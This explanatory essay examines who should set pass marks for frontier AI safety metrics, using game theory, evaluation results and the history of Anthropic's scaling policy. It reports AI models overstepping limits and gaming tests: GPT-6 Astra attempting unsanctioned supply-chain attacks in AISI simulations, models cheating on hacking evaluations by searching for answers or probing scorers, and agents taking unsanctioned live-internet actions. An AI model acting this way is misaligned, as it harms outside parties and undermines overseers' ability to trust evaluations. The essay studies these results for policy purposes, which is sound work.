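# Who moves first on AI safety metrics when regulators and developers wait for each other

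## What it takes to fix an AI safety metric

Governments often wait for the industry to agree on safety measures for advanced AI before requiring them, while the companies that build the systems won't adopt costly measures until all their rivals have to. Meanwhile, nobody sets the numerical thresholds for deciding whether a system is safe enough.

Several kinds of organization could settle AI safety metrics. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among them), know the systems best and run most of the tests. Regulators such as the European Commission can make a requirement binding. Standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization write technical specifications that laws and contracts can refer to. Outside evaluators test models but don't build them. They include METR, an American nonprofit, and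 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which is part of a government ministry. Insurers and large buyers make no rules for the industry, but they can refuse to provide cover or make a purchase.

These parties would have to agree on a safety metric, which has five parts. It needs a quantity to measure, a test procedure detailed enough that two testers would get about the same answer, and a pass mark that separates acceptance from refusal. It also needs a party to judge whether a system has met the mark, and a consequence for failing, such as a delayed release or an extra safeguard. A measurement without the last three parts can still be informative, but it doesn't determine what happens to the system.

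American aviation has had all five for decades. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites the Federal Aviation Administration's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour on the probability of failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. The manufacturer supports its figure with an engineering analysis, and the agency judges the analysis and refuses to certify an aircraft that doesn't meet the limit. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

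Most AI measurements define a quantity and a procedure for measuring it, but no threshold for passing or failing. METR's widely shared "time horizon" rates tasks by how long human testers need for them, then tracks the length of task that the best models can complete. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), that length doubled every four months on the original plot. No point on the plot marks a model as too dangerous to release. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers three more quantities: how much of its AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and where the computing power goes. Anthropic published them to show outsiders what happens inside the company, not to pass or fail a model.

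Some developers go further in their own safety policies, though they usually define thresholds in words rather than numbers. One company's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), places a model in the critical category if it "would uniquely enable execution of a threat scenario". Two careful people could read "uniquely enable" differently. In 2026, OpenAI applied a threshold of this sort to its model GPT-6 Astra, which had broken out of a browser's protections and taken full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI concluded that Astra met its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and listed the safeguards that such a model requires. This loosely includes all five parts, but OpenAI both set the threshold and judged its own model against it.

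### The September 2026 test of GPT-6 Astra

A result AISI published about the same model shows how much work remains once someone has a good number. In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with several models. It found that in 10 of the runs, an AI agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI staff then built a simulation to see how readily OpenAI's models would do something similar.

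*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the model would leave the networks it was allowed to attack and tamper with software that outsiders maintain. Each run gave the model a difficult security exercise, a list of the permitted networks, a record of failed earlier attempts and what looked like an internet connection left on by accident. Other AI models simulated everything the tested model touched, so nothing real was at risk. The testers ran each of 100 scenarios five times. AI graders classified the results, and people checked the graders' work.

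Astra reached the most severe stage, an attempt to get malicious code into an outsider's project, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). GPT-5.5 never reached that stage, though it was tested on a smaller set of scenarios. OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block such activity, were switched off in all these runs because AISI wanted to measure what the model attempts when nothing intervenes (AISI, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*).

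So there is a quantity and a procedure, both documented in detail. What rate would be acceptable?

Zero is the natural answer, since a company would dismiss a human tester who did this once. But the 29.2% figure doesn't estimate how often Astra would do it in ordinary use, because the scenarios came from a prompt that described which situations tend to draw the behaviour out. No test can demonstrate a rate of zero, either. A tester who sees no failures in *n* independent runs can rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above roughly 3/*n* (solve (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 for small *p*). After fifty clean runs, the true rate could still be about 6%. Showing that the rate is no higher than one in a million would take about three million clean runs.

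"No worse than the previous model" is another candidate, and European transport regulation has a similar rule. Astra fails it badly on AISI's test but passes on OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI reported in its safety overview that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Both results can be right because the two organisations tested different things, but whether Astra passes then depends on which test is chosen. The baseline can also get worse over time. If Astra becomes the baseline, its successor can attack outsiders in 29% of runs and still pass. Ziosi and colleagues warn of this "boiling frog" dynamic, in which risk rises across the industry while each comparison looks acceptable.

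A fixed threshold, say 10%, avoids the drift, but whether a model meets it can depend on the wording of the test. On the ten scenarios that had most often triggered the behaviour, Astra reached the most severe stage in 26 of 50 runs (52%). Souly and colleagues then added one sentence to the instructions, stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, and the count fell to 4 of 49 (8%). That change would turn a clear fail into a pass, though an uncertain one, since with 49 runs the 95% confidence interval around 8% runs from about 2% to 20%. A standard would have to specify the exact wording of the instructions, and someone would then have to argue that real users write instructions like that.

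AISI, a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, did not name an acceptable rate, and its report attaches no consequence to any rate. The testers concluded that defences outside the model, such as sandboxing and monitoring, are increasingly critical. OpenAI could set an acceptable rate for itself, and it describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use.

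An independent evaluator would be a more credible judge, but evaluators depend on developers for access. METR (2026) examined GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI's communications and legal staff approval over the published summary. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) concerns a quantity that one of Anthropic's own safety thresholds depends on. In it, METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust, which is awkward when an evaluator's verdict might stop a product launch.

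### Inputs, capabilities and behaviour

AISI's rate measures how a model behaves when it gets the chance. Lawmakers and developers have more often relied on two other kinds of metric, which are easier to obtain but further from what people mean by "safe".

Input measures count what goes into a model. The usual one is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A developer can calculate it in advance and the model's behavior can't affect it, which helps explain why some American state laws use 10^26 operations to decide which models they cover. But it doesn't account for some operations contributing more to a model's capability than others. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) pointed out that lawmakers in the United States, Europe, Britain and China were assuming that more capable models would come from ever larger pretraining, the first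 stage of training. Developers were meanwhile turning to "reasoning", extra computation when a model is used, which a count of training operations leaves out.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed a different measure, pretraining loss. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing the company's loss curve. Loss measures how well a model compresses text at the end of pretraining, so it reflects better algorithms as well as more compute. Under Pachocki's plan, developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. This plan is unusually close to a complete metric, but loss ignores reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code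 and solve science problems, so two models with equal loss could have very different capabilities.

Capability measures test for that directly, for example by checking whether a model can break into a network or help with a weapon. Most company thresholds are of this type. Ziosi and colleagues describe them as a proxy for risk, because they leave out how likely the harm is and who might try to cause it. A strong model with good safeguards may well be safer than a weaker one with none, but a capability score doesn't account for safeguards. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, makes the related complaint that companies check for dangerous abilities they hope not to find, which is different from verifying that a system is safe or reliable.

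Measures of behaviour and safeguards come closest to that, but their coverage is limited. Souly's team looked for one type of misconduct in a limited set of scenarios, and considered it very unlikely that they had found every form of bad behaviour. The 29.2% figure is for the bare model, while customers get the model with its filters on, so a pass mark for one would not apply to the other. Boulbaba Ben Amor of the AI company Inception urged policymakers to evaluate whole products for roughly this reason, according to ITU.

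### Why the pass mark is hard to set

Even if the parties agreed on the kind of metric, the number would still be hard to set, partly because tests so quickly become too easy. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on December 1, 2026, covers a new simulated corporate network called Zero Energy. It was the hardest AISI had built, with no deliberately planted way in. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. A set-up error gave the model a head start, and the simulation had no security team watching. Even so, this new test already can't rank GPT-6.2 Astra against a stronger model, because GPT-6.2 Astra passed it every time.

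Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities they track are getting harder to measure, and METR has had to add much longer tasks to its suite. Newsroom America reported that when METR asked models to devise new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. A legislature that wrote a particular test into law would probably have to amend the law within a year or so.

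Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. In AISI's simulations this may have made Astra behave worse, the opposite of the usual worry. In its written reasoning, Astra sometimes cited the artificial surroundings as a justification for attacking. But it was inconsistent about what was artificial. It at times described the same target as real and then as simulated, and it once declared a 64-character string fake because it counted only 63 characters. Souly and colleagues think awareness of the simulation may explain part of the rise from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, but they can't say how much. A standard-setter could correct for a bias of known size, but here even the direction is uncertain.

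Once a score matters, whoever is being tested also has a reason to game it by raising the score without improving what it stands for. AI models already do a version of this without any regulator involved. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the institute checked tried to cheat on its hacking tests, for instance by searching the internet for solutions or probing the scoring software. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder. AISI reviews transcripts by hand to keep successful cheating out of its published results. METR had a harder time with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose detected cheating rate was the highest of any public model it had evaluated with its standard software. METR found that the model's time horizon depended heavily on how the evaluators detected and treated the cheating. A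 regulator using that measurement to set a pass mark would have needed a rule for cheating before it could decide whether the model passed.

Developers can game a metric too, by training towards the test or arranging to fall just under a threshold. Ziosi and colleagues raise this as a weakness of classification schemes generally. The evidence from AISI and METR is about models, not companies, and companies have had little to game because AI has so few binding pass marks.

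The last difficulty is measuring the risk of the most serious harms. Aircraft engineers calculate a one-in-a-billion failure rate from the known failure rates of parts, rather than flying for billions of hours to confirm it, and they can check their estimates against a long record of accidents. AI has no comparable set of parts with known failure rates, and the feared catastrophes, such as an engineered pandemic, have not happened. Chris Meserole, one of the experts whose views ITU collected, argued that risks which can appear quickly and at "extreme scale" need entirely new instruments to identify them in advance. The closest thing to a record so far is a handful of incidents like AISI's own in July 2026, where investigators catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by a single model. Such a count can show that a type of failure occurs, but it is far too small to estimate how often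 that failure would end in disaster. Insurers, who normally price a risk from past losses, have little other data to use.

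## Why each side gains by waiting

These measurement problems would slow down even people eager to set a pass mark, and regulators and frontier developers have reasons to wait. Whoever goes first takes a loss it could have avoided by letting someone else set or adopt the metric. The loss differs between the two sides, and both have been fairly open about what worries them.

### What regulators stand to lose

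A regulator that moves early risks setting the wrong pass mark. A pass mark that is too strict keeps useful systems off the market, and one that is too loose gives a dangerous system official approval. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American agency for measurement and technical standards, argued in *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024) that a standard which gets ahead of the science "may prove unhelpful, counterproductive, or even technically incoherent". But waiting is risky too, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this an "evidence dilemma": policymakers who act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

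NIST considered some of the field ready for standards, though. It sorted possible topics into three tiers and put methods and metrics for testing AI in the top one, "urgently needed and ready for standardization", with the caveat that some sub-topics needed more study. It placed testing datasets a tier lower, and techniques for explaining a model's outputs at the bottom. A regulator can cite unfinished science as a reason to delay parts of a safety metric, but NIST's ranking doesn't support delaying all of it.

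Regulators also know less than the companies they would regulate. Developers know what data they used, what safety problems came up during development and how their models did on internal tests. Bengio and colleagues note that much of this stays undisclosed. In 2023 BBB National Programs, an American nonprofit that runs self-regulation schemes, analysed a sample of the comments a US government agency had received on holding AI companies accountable. According to its summary, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, all the commenters agreed that the federal government needed more AI expertise.

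A regulator that doubts its own judgement can look for a consensus to adopt. NIST said that policymakers in the United States and abroad were looking to standards bodies to turn their high-level principles into practical guidance. American policy is that this work should be voluntary and market-driven, with the federal government as one participant among many. That policy survived a change of administration, after which *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (Dunietz, Latonero and Roberts, 2025) was reissued with only minor editorial updates.

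Consensus is a demanding condition, however. The International Organization for Standardization defines it as the absence of sustained opposition on substantial issues from "any important part of the concerned interests". Frontier developers are clearly an important part, so a regulator who waits for consensus is waiting for their consent, which they can withhold for as long as they like.

The Collingridge dilemma underlies all this. Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, observed that people can steer a technology easily while it is new, but don't yet know what it will do. By the time they know, it has become too embedded in economic and social life to change without great expense. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, attributes this partly to groups that build up around a technology, have an interest in its continuance, and obstruct control.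 A regulator that imposes a pass mark before a model's release delays the developer. If it imposes the same pass mark two years later, it may have to take a working tool away from hospitals and banks, which will object along with the developer.

Collingridge thought decision-makers should favor choices they can reverse and correct rather than aim for better prediction, though people sometimes use his dilemma to argue for patience. For a safety metric, this might mean a pass mark that has an expiry date or that an agency must review every year. Such a rule would make a mistake less damaging for the regulator, but it would be less attractive to a developer deciding whether to spend heavily on meeting a number that might soon change.

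### What developers stand to lose

Developers mostly fear losing ground to each other. Bengio and colleagues point out that a company risks losing market share to a less cautious competitor if it delays a release for more testing, and Anthropic relies on the same logic when it calls safety a collective-action problem. A government may likewise hesitate to slow its own developers if it believes that other countries won't adopt comparable measures.

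A developer that sets a numerical safety threshold can also be held to it. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. The IAPP article notes that the Federal Trade Commission can enforce such commitments under laws on unfair and deceptive acts, because they are public statements about a company's business. A company that makes no commitment avoids this risk. If OpenAI had set 10% as the highest passing result on AISI's supply-chain test, GPT-6 Astra would have publicly failed with 29.2%.

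When companies discuss government rules, they tend to stress instead that officials can't keep up. Commenters in BBB National Programs' sample preferred self-regulation, arguing that standards dictated by public bodies would quickly go out of date. The organisation sells self-regulation, so it had an interest in this finding, but the argument is common. Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, told NIST that voluntary standards allow companies to adapt, and agreed that scientific work should fill gaps in understanding before anyone writes a standard.

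In the same sample of comments, industry groups generally resisted mandates, even for tools they considered helpful. Worry about rivals alone should have led them to welcome mandates, since a rule that binds everyone removes the advantage of ignoring it. They also seem to value control over their own methods, and some may doubt that a mandate would reach every competitor.

The market does give developers some reason to move early. In the economic model of *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), businesses that build products on an AI model bear costs when it misbehaves, so they will pay its provider more for a safer one. Competition among those businesses generally increases the provider's investment in safety. Audits and fines increase it further, though they also reduce the profits from using AI and might slow its adoption. The market incentive is weaker when the harm falls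 on third parties, as in a cyberattack on their software.

### Developers against each other

A simple game shows how strongly the outcome depends on what a developer gains by holding out. Suppose two developers must each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to adopt a costly safeguard. The payoffs below are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

| A developer's own payoff | Its rival adopts | Its rival doesn't adopt |
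|---|---|---|
| It adopts | 2 | −5 |
| It doesn't adopt (assurance game) | 1 | 0 |
| It doesn't adopt (prisoner's dilemma) | 3 | 0 |

If a holdout gets 1 while its rival adopts, each developer prefers to do whatever the other does. Game theorists call this an assurance game. It has two stable outcomes, everyone adopting and nobody adopting, and both developers prefer the first. But a developer that adopts alone gets −5, so neither will adopt unless it is confident that the other will too. Let *p* be the probability that the rival adopts. Adopting then yields 2*p* − 5(1 − *p*) on average, and holding out yields *p*. Adopting is better only when 7*p* − 5 > *p*, or *p* > 5/6 (about 83%). A developer that thinks its rival is 80% likely to adopt will still hold out.

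If the holdout instead gets 3, perhaps because it wins customers while its rival is busy testing, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Holding out is better whatever the rival does (3 against 2 if the rival adopts, 0 against −5 if it doesn't), so both hold out and get 0. Confidence no longer helps, because even a developer that is certain its rival will adopt does better by holding out.

A penalty for holding out can change this. Once it exceeds 1, a holdout facing an adopter gets less than 2, so neither developer would abandon joint adoption. But a penalty of 2 is not enough to make either developer go first, because one that expects its rival to hold out gets −2 by holding out too and −5 by adopting alone. That penalty turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which adopting is the better choice when *p* is above 3/4. Adopting is best regardless of what the rival does only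 if the penalty exceeds 5. These are expected penalties, so a fine of 20 with a one-in-ten chance of enforcement counts as 2.

Whether developers face a prisoner's dilemma probably depends on the safeguard. If it delays a release by a day, a developer gains little by skipping it when others don't, so a joint announcement and some way of checking compliance might be enough to get everyone to adopt it. If it holds back a model for six months, the situation looks much more like a prisoner's dilemma.

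Real developers also interact repeatedly and can watch each other, which a one-shot game ignores. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously choose how fast to advance their AI capabilities while a safety threshold rises at a fixed speed. Whenever the leading firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. If that risk is low, racing is an equilibrium but lasting joint restraint isn't. At intermediate risk, both racing and "pacing" (slowing down to let safety catch up) are possible, as in the assurance game. At high risk, only pacing is an equilibrium. The firms in this model care about disaster only because it would end their profits, so self-interest alone can produce restraint if the danger is great enough.

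Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it gains more by cheating. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that both firms know exactly where the safety threshold is and how far they have gone past it. This amounts to assuming an agreed metric, which actual developers don't have.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) suggests that people respond more to a rival's conduct than to the size of the risk. Participants in pairs repeatedly chose between "Safe" development, which moved them forward one step, and "Unsafe" development, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate reward but raised their own chance of a setback. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The researchers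 had predicted that a higher maximum would reduce Unsafe choices, but they found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups. Participants were more likely to choose Unsafe when their opponent had just done so, and those who had fallen behind also tended to choose it more often.

The effect of falling behind is the less certain finding, because it was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis but not in another. Both findings about rivals came from exploratory analysis after the planned predictions had failed, and participants in an online-style game aren't executives. Still, the pattern fits the assurance game, in which a developer that sees its rival cut corners will lower its estimate of *p*.

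### The regulator against the industry

The regulator or the industry could set a metric that both would use, but each would prefer the other to do the work. Bliss and Nalebuff (1984) studied this kind of problem in *Dragon-slaying and ballroom dancing*: every villager wants the dragon dead but would rather a neighbour fought it. In their model, everyone values the result equally, but each person's cost of acting is known only to them. People wait for someone else to act, and those with low costs give way first. Economists call this a war of attrition.

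We can calculate how long the sides wait in a simplified version where each knows what the other would lose by setting the metric. Let the metric be worth *v* to each side, and let whichever side sets it lose *c*, which is less than *v*. For the regulator, *c* might include legal challenges and blame for a bad number. For the industry, it might include the burden of testing and disclosing the results. Let *r* be the discount rate, the yearly rate at which a delayed benefit loses value.

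A side that gives way now gains *v* − *c*. If it waits a short time d*t* instead, the delay costs it *r*(*v* − *c*)d*t*. But if the other side gives way at a rate of λ per year, there is a chance of λd*t* that this happens in the meantime, which would save it *c*. The two sides can keep each other guessing only if the expected saving equals the cost of delay:

λ*c* = *r*(*v* − *c*), so λ = *r*(*v* − *c*)/*c*.

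Waiting would be better if λ were higher, and giving way at once would be better if it were lower. *Multiple-Player War of Attrition with Asymmetric Private Values* (Li, 2023) derives the same expression as the rate at which a player is indifferent between acting and waiting a little longer.

With *v* = 10, *c* = 4 and *r* = 0.10, again invented numbers, each side gives way at a rate of 0.10 × 6/4 = 0.15 a year. Since either can end the wait, the combined rate is 0.30 and the expected wait is 1/0.30, or about 3.3 years. If *c* doubles to 8, the rate falls to 0.025 each and the expected wait rises to 20 years. Although *v* still exceeds *c*, there is about a 61% chance that neither side has set the metric after a decade. Collingridge's advice to keep decisions reversible helps here, because anything that makes an early mistake less harmful reduces *c*.

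A third party, such as an insurer or a large buyer, may act as a tie-breaker by setting the metric, at a rate of *m* per year and at no cost to either side. A weak tie-breaker lengthens the wait, because each side can now be spared the cost by either its opponent or the third party. The rates at which these two act must still add up to 0.15 for a side to be willing to act itself, so each side's own rate falls by *m*, until it reaches zero.

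| Cost *c* | Tie-breaker's rate *m* | Each side's own rate | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | none | 0.15 | 3.3 years |
| 8 | none | 0.025 | 20 years |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 5 years |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0 | 2.5 years |

With *m* = 0.10, the combined rate is 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.20, so the metric takes five years on average. The worst case is *m* = 0.15, where both sides stop trying and an outsider takes 6.7 years on average. An outsider delivers the metric sooner than the two sides would have without one only if *m* is above 0.30.

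Neither side loses from the longer wait when *m* is 0.10. Each can still gain 6 by giving way at once, and in equilibrium it also expects 6 from waiting, because the greater chance of getting the metric from the other side makes up for the delay. People exposed to unsafe systems in the meantime do lose, but they aren't players in this game.

### What the waiting game leaves out

The calculation describes one equilibrium among several. If everyone expects the regulator to give way, the industry can refuse forever and the regulator does best to act at once. The reverse is equally stable. Reputation could decide which equilibrium occurs. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2009) suggests that IBM in computing and AT&T in American telecommunications may once have been the companies everyone expected to set the standard.

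The two sides also differ in how much they want a metric, and each has to guess how much the other wants one. Li finds that, other things equal, a player acts earlier if it is less patient or if acting is less of a burden to it. A player also acts earlier if the others believe it cares more, because they then wait longer in the expectation that it will act. Regulators and developers therefore both have a reason to understate how much they want a metric.

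In practice a developer will prefer a test its own models do well on, so it is also a simplification to assume that both sides want the same metric. Farrell and Simcoe examine this kind of dispute, in which two sponsors each hold out for their own proposal until one concedes. They define vested interest as the extra share that the winner gets, divided by the loser's share. Greater vested interest leads to longer delay. If winning is worth twice as much as losing, a sponsor will hold out against a rival proposal that it knows to be up to twice as good as its own.

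The one benefit of delay in their model is that the sponsor of the better proposal holds out longer and wins. But they caution that large firms may be able to wait longer for other reasons, so the process may favour those firms' proposals regardless of quality. It can also be very slow. They cite the International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body, whose 1991 annual report gave an average development time of 87 months. A frontier model would be several generations out of date by then.

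Farrell and Simcoe's results are more favorable to outside intervention than the calculation above. In their model, a neutral party that doesn't know which proposal is better can still improve matters by letting the sponsors argue for a while and then choosing at random. The neutral party could be a government agency with a deadline, a committee member with the deciding vote or a large customer that bypasses the committee. Timing matters because expecting a late intervention only slows concessions. Morath (2011) likewise found that a time limit strongly affects how efficiently a group of potential volunteers gets something done.

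A company could also act on its own while the committee is still negotiating. *Coordination through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compares committees, which negotiate before anyone commits, with markets, where one firm commits and others may follow. Committees were slower but more likely to reach agreement, and did better overall even allowing for the value of speed. A mixture, in which negotiation continued while any firm remained free to commit on its own, did better still. But the paper is about compatibility, where a firm usually gains by matching the others. A developer that commits to a safety metric can hope its rivals will follow if they are in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma they would benefit from its commitment without matching it.

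The model also treats the industry as one player, although the industry can give way only if several rivals solve the adoption problem among themselves. It holds *v* and *c* constant for years, but a serious accident could suddenly make a metric more valuable, and growing dependence on AI could make any strict pass mark more burdensome to impose.

### Moving early to keep the law away

In the waiting game, each side either fixes the whole metric or does nothing. In practice, developers can also adopt a weaker metric of their own. This can make sense if they expect a regulator or other outsider to impose a metric more burdensome than theirs. That expectation makes waiting less attractive to them, whereas waiting becomes more attractive if they expect an outsider to fix the metric without burdening them.

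*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) provides the standard theory, using pollution as its example. Firms first choose how much to clean up voluntarily. Consumers see the result and decide whether to pay for a campaign to lobby for a law. If they lobby, firms lobby back, and the government sets a rule between what the two sides want. Firms can prevent the campaign by cleaning up just enough that consumers no longer think it is worth the expense.

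Whether firms act voluntarily to head off a law depends on how hard it is for the public to organise. If it is very hard, nobody threatens a law and firms have no reason to act. If it is very easy, firms would have to clean up so much to prevent a campaign that they may prefer to face one. Firms act voluntarily between these extremes, and over a wider range when they can coordinate. Maxwell and colleagues therefore see a case for antitrust policy that lets an industry agree on voluntary measures.

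Their evidence comes from 17 toxic chemicals that American law did not restrict at the time. Total releases fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992. Releases were lower in states where a larger share of people belonged to conservation groups, which the researchers used as a proxy for the threat of regulation. Their statistical method accounted for the possibility that pollution led people to join. But the federal government began requiring public disclosure of such releases in 1987, and Maxwell and colleagues think this probably increased the threat in most states. The apparently voluntary reductions may therefore have needed mandatory measurement to get started.

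In theory, under certain assumptions about lobbying, voluntary action that forestalls a law leaves both firms and consumers better off than a political fight would have, because both save the cost of fighting. The outcome can still be further from what is best for society than the law would have been. The theory also assumes that firms can't go back on their promises, for instance because they have built a cleaner process into their factories. A frontier developer can rewrite its safety policy much more easily than a manufacturer can rebuild a plant.

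Later experiments tested how the public side of this bargain responds. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports that fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes dissuaded voters, activists and government officials from seeking much stricter rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. A developer hoping to avoid a law therefore gains more from a pledge if its rivals make it too, and may gain more from a weak pledge that they will all sign than from a strict one it would have to keep on its own.

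## Company safety frameworks and the clauses about competitors

Developers have made most of their safety pledges in frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies that set out which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic issued the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar policies. Several laws that require frameworks drew on these policies. Anthropic has revised its own policy eight times, and its log of the changes shows how it came to make its most demanding promises depend on what its rivals do.

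### The escape clause, 2023 to 2025

The original policy defined a series of AI Safety Levels, each a package of safeguards for models of a given capability. If Anthropic couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment. The policy made an exception for an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and AI would help with the defence.

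In the second version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. But as Williams and Freund point out, it also widened the exception into a general competitor clause. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection. It would then invest significantly in persuading the US government to act. A rival with weaker safeguards is much more likely than one about to cause a catastrophe, so the promised pause now depended heavily on what competitors did. Many readers still took the promise as binding, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

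The second version also had fewer numbers. The first required tests every three months and a sixfold buffer between a tested model and the danger level. Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and it lengthened the interval to six months so that staff wouldn't rush. It dropped the fixed buffer because its tests couldn't support such a precise figure. These reasons are sensible, but a rival that had never published a testing interval couldn't have missed a deadline in the same way.

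Anthropic activated its third safety level, ASL-3, in May 2025. ASL-3 includes filters meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons, and security measures to stop thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In the same month, Anthropic decided that ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that outsiders were more likely to trick their way past the filters.

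Another threshold in Anthropic's policy applied to models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. If a model reached it, Anthropic had to publish a case explaining how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached this threshold, but said that ruling it out was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later it replaced the policy with one whose only threshold for research automation was higher.

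### What version 3 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lists two sets of safeguards for each capability threshold: those Anthropic plans to adopt whatever its rivals do, and those it thinks every frontier developer would have to adopt to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic says it can't commit to the second set on its own. It argues that if one developer stops to build safeguards while the rest carry on, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet.

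Security against state-backed thieves is the clearest example of a measure that moved from commitment to recommendation. RAND, an American research institute, grades the protection of model weights on a five-level scale, where Security Level 4 is meant to stop attackers with the resources of a state. The old policy called for roughly this level once models became capable enough. Version 3 includes it only in the recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic itself promises to keep its ASL-3 protections and to fund ambitious research into better security.

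Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, saw no plausible way for Anthropic to secure its models against state-backed attackers within about two years. Anthropic would have had to pause development, potentially for years, or restrict the use of its models so severely that the effect was similar. The benefit would also depend on other companies, because a state that can't steal Anthropic's model may steal an equally capable one from a less secure rival. Acting alone would still protect Anthropic's most valuable asset, but the company would bear the whole burden for a fraction of the public benefit.

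The new policy relies mainly on disclosure instead of a pause. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that gives its view of the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally, and its reasons for going ahead. The chief executive and a designated safety officer approve each report. If the case for going ahead rests largely on the claim that rivals' models pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must also approve the report. A separate Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public, dated goals that Anthropic says it will grade itself on but does not treat as hard commitments.

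Disclosure exposes Anthropic to criticism. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in the first Risk Report and found that the section didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a survey too small and loosely worded to provide much evidence about risk. But the policy doesn't require the company to change anything after a bad review.

### Three promises about competitors

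Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, 2026, has an appendix with three promises that depend on competitors. Two apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | Evidence Anthropic needs | What it will do | Will it delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead, with a highly capable model built or imminent | Clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
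| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that all those with such models, now or soon, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction | Yes, until it has caught up |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that it is significantly better and would cost Anthropic no more | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The table has no row for a close race in which one serious competitor is careless, even though Anthropic gave that situation as its reason for rewriting the policy. The company says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover, but it doesn't promise to.

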